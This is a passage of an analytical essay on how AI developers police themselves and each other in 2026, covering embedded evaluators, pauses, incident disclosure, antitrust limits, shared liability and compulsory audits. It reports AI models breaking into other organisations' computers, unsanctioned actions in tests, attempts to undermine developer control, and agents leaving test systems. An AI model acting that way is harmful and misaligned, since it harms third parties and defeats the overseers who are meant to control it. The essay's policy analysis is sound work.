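Outside experts used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work within a company and see roughly what its staff see. Apollo evaluates AI models, so it would benefit from the extra work. But one of the models in the attack was an unreleased prototype, and testing only finished products cannot show how a prototype behaves.

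Anthropic started first, naming the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish its results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture's independence is still doubtful, since Anthropic pays for its work and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against commercial ties of this kind.

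OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developer's control over them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests in a six-week pilot. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work.

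The terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

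Apollo secured some protection for its findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

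OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The three said afterwards that they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise. Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to tell them what to look for, and other employees may now be more cautious, though the dismissals don't show that OpenAI wanted to weaken the evaluations.

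None of these evaluators can stop a training run, and unlike the nuclear institute, none reports to the developer's rivals. METR is the closest to a common inspector because it works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has no grades to announce and no insurer that would act on them.

### Pauses and pledges

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy therefore doesn't require a pause when the race is close, which is when developers are most tempted to skip precautions. A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause achieves little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later.

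After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again, more broadly, in late September. Each pause followed misbehavior by the company's own models. The pauses are good evidence that a failure makes a developer more careful for a while, but they don't show that it makes rivals more careful.

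Disclosure spread between companies. OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three break-ins, the earliest from April. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed. *The Courtesy Regime* noted that neither Google nor Meta had reported anything similar as of early August. Both have since said that their AI hacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. One developer's admission may make it easier for others to admit incidents, or make them expect to be found out if they don't.

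In September, people at several companies called for more ambitious measures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved the problem of controlling its models well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought both it and OpenAI were acting irresponsibly. Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" then proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination across the industry, and coordination between governments. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators.

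Mark Zuckerberg didn't join them. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Two weeks later he signed the accord, which asked each company to control its own models and set no limit on how fast it could develop them. Only the first of Amodei's three steps has clearly begun.

### Why the developers acted

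If fear of shared disgrace motivated developers, they might be expected to mention it. The accord comes closest when its signatories call each company responsible for developing its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Zuckerberg also wrote that the accord should give people more confidence in what each laboratory builds. Both statements imply that the companies need public trust, but neither mentions the danger that one company could destroy it for the others.

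Public statements are poor evidence of whether AI companies adopt safety measures to protect the industry's image, because an executive who wants to reassure customers is unlikely to give that as the reason. The unnamed insiders who are rehearsing for a backlash against all AI companies sound more like the nuclear executives who called themselves hostages.

Most of those who called for restraint cited the danger itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making models do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Someone who believes this doesn't need a reputational motive to call for restraint. Coxon gave up his job, which is better evidence of conviction than a statement that required no sacrifice. But many people with similar fears still work on more powerful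 models, so conviction alone has not been enough to slow the companies.

Legal risk is another plausible motive. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its four evaluators, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI must have negotiated the agreements before the suit, so the suit didn't cause them, but the company had known for months that lawsuits were likely. Anthropic disclosed more incidents in October, the month it filed to sell shares to the public. A company that hides serious problems from new investors can face expensive claims.

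Altman's promise also looks like ordinary competition over reputation. If OpenAI had not matched Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators, it would have seemed the less safe company. Such competition works best when the public can tell developers apart, whereas the argument from shared reputation depends on the public being unable to do so. Competition also rewards promises more reliably than performance. The September pledge, for example, received far more attention than the details in November.

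If a developer gave something up to make a rival safer, that would be a clearer sign that it cared about the industry's shared reputation. There are few public examples of this. Developers have mostly changed their own practices, made promises that depend on what rivals do, or asked governments to act.

### What one developer can do about another

Developers could publicly criticise a careless rival, since they understand its technology better than most journalists do. But when OpenAI described a British government test with 19 unsanctioned events, it said that two involved its own models and the rest involved models from another laboratory, which it didn't name. Infosecurity Magazine soon reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen harmful activity by models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. If these were the same events, the institute was more willing than OpenAI to name the other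 developer. OpenAI may have been bound by confidentiality, but a company that has just had its own incident is also in a weak position to accuse others.

Developers can also test one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 and published the results. Any company can test a rival's public model without permission, but it can't see the rival's unreleased models or how the rival supervises them, which is where the trouble began in 2026. A bad result from a competitor is also easy to dismiss as marketing.

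Cloud providers have more power in principle, because a developer can't train a large model without computers. A provider could require outside audits in its contracts and suspend a customer that refused them. But Google and Amazon, which supply Anthropic with computing, also own parts of it, so suspending it would damage their own investments. Google, Meta and xAI have their own data centres. No provider is publicly known to have cut off a frontier developer over safety.

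Large customers can set conditions too. Desai argues that executives need to know who assessed a developer, which safeguards the assessor examined and what it left out. The American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, now offer a joint assessment with quarterly tests. An insurer could charge lower premiums to developers that pass, as the nuclear industry's insurer does for plants with good grades. But customers mainly want to protect themselves and may not care about risks to others. Some even want fewer safeguards. In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop restrictions on how the military could use its models.

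The remaining option is to support binding law, which lets a developer accept expensive precautions without falling behind its competitors. In the earlier example of five developers with one reputation, all five would accept a rule costing each of them several times what any would spend on its own. In June, Amodei announced a legislative proposal from Anthropic and promised substantial money to support it. According to The Decoder, it would require developers of the most capable models to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them.

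OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules in September. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory audits in Massachusetts and other states. Dean Ball, then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that he wanted there to be a policy on reporting serious incidents, and that OpenAI and other companies did not have one. A company can sincerely prefer one national law to many state laws, but if Congress passes nothing, blocking the state laws leaves no law in place.

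### Antitrust, secrets and outsiders

American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so some kinds of policing are much riskier legally than others. Sharing a warning about a dangerous fault is unlikely to harm customers, but an agreement to delay new models reduces what customers can buy. An agreement to deny a reckless rival computing power could look like an illegal boycott.

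Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers pause related work as well. In antitrust cases, courts often apply a *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, thinks that genuine cooperation on safety would plausibly pass, but suggests that lawmakers write an explicit exemption to remove the doubt. They have reason to do so, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that it was justified in banning competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe work.

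Antitrust law still allows each developer to pause on its own and all of them to lobby for a law that slows everyone. This could partly explain why executives ask governments to impose restraint instead of agreeing on it among themselves. Antitrust law could also be a convenient excuse, because it doesn't stop a company from spending more on its own safety.

Trade secrets are a more practical obstacle. Nuclear companies could lend inspectors to one another because they seldom competed for customers, but an engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI might learn training methods worth billions of dollars. Non-profit evaluators reduce this problem, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. But some of what evaluators learn has to stay secret because competitors want it or criminals could use it.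 Hoefer adds that a candid incident report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when.

Even a perfect agreement among the leading developers would not cover many possible sources of disaster. Some companies release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers showed in June that such models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The company that released a model can't recall the copies or search their records for misbehaviour. People might blame the whole AI industry for such a worm, just as depositors' fears in 1907 spread from trust companies that New York's clearing house had never supervised.

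Developers in other countries are also outside the accord. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. The two governments have discussed an emergency system for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Singapore's prime minister proposed in October that willing countries start with a small pilot to share incident reports. The pilot would help governments learn from failures abroad, but it would not let an American developer discipline a Chinese one.

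### An inspection institute for AI

An institute like the nuclear industry's could send expert teams into each developer, grade its safety and share the grades privately with all the chief executives. Some conditions favour this. Six signatories are easy to gather, and METR already has experience at two of them. If executives ignored the inspectors, the inspectors could go to the accord's board committees, as the nuclear institute went to the board over Peach Bottom. A common institute could also compare developers by the same standard, which separate evaluators with separate contracts can't do.

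The main objection is that a careless developer could ignore its grade, because it can train a model without a licence or the kind of insurance the nuclear industry has. An institute founded by the companies alone might therefore set high standards but expel no one, like Responsible Care in its first decade. Congress could prevent this by requiring developers to join before they train the largest models, but it would then have to stop the biggest members from using the institute to keep out new competitors.

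### Liability for a rival's disaster

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky that developer was. He bases the idea on the state associations through which insurers cover a failed insurer's policyholders.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that five developers are worth $100 billion each and one of them causes a disaster costing $300 billion. That developer pays all $100 billion it is worth, and its four rivals share the remaining $200 billion of the cost. Suppose also that some precaution at the first developer would cut the yearly chance of this disaster from 1% to 0.5%.

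| Rival | Share of the remaining cost | Payment after a disaster | Average saving per year from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $80 billion | $400 million |
| B | 30% | $60 billion | $300 million |
| C | 20% | $40 billion | $200 million |
| D | 10% | $20 billion | $100 million |

The precaution would save the first developer $500 million a year, so that developer wouldn't spend $1 billion on it. Its rivals would save another $1 billion between them and could profitably pay part of the cost. Unlike a shared reputation, this liability wouldn't depend on whether the public blamed the whole industry, and it would provide money for the victims. Friedman expects the liability to lead developers to share safety tools, agree on audits and form their own insurance funds.

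The usual objection is moral hazard, since a developer may take more risks if others will pay for some of the damage. Friedman would make the guilty developer spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything. He adds that the public already bears any damage beyond that point, and that rivals would at least have a reason to object to recklessness. This answer is convincing within limits, because a developer that would lose everything in either case has no new reason to be careless.

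The formula for dividing the cost is a more serious weakness. Friedman suggests estimating risk from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly measure how large a developer is. A developer could lower its share by shrinking, but not by supervising its agents better, unless the formula also included inspection results. The scheme also gives rivals a reason to intervene in a careless company, but no right to enter it or stop its work. And it wouldn't cover the worst cases. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, of which the five developers in the example could together pay about 3%.

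### Compulsory audits

Some states, including Illinois, have moved towards requiring audits by law. A legal requirement solves a problem with voluntary schemes, in which the companies that most need checking can refuse to join or choose a lenient auditor. It also prevents rivals from saving money by skipping audits that a careful developer pays for. Anthropic's proposal includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that developers can't shop for lenient ones. Desai suggests minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the auditors' own work.

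The main objection is that auditors may certify procedures without making anyone safer. When the chemical industry brought in outside auditors, researchers found no significant effect on accidents, although pollution seemed to fall. Few people know how to audit a frontier model, and a developer could pass by showing that it has a monitoring team, a board committee and a written plan. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators instead try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. For instance, an evaluator could test whether the developer's monitors detect an agent that leaves its test system.

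Auditors would be more trustworthy if outsiders could check their verdicts against what happened later, as compulsory emissions reports let researchers do for Responsible Care. If a law required AI developers to report incidents and near misses, even harmless ones, outsiders could check whether developers that passed their audits still had agents breaking into other people's computers.
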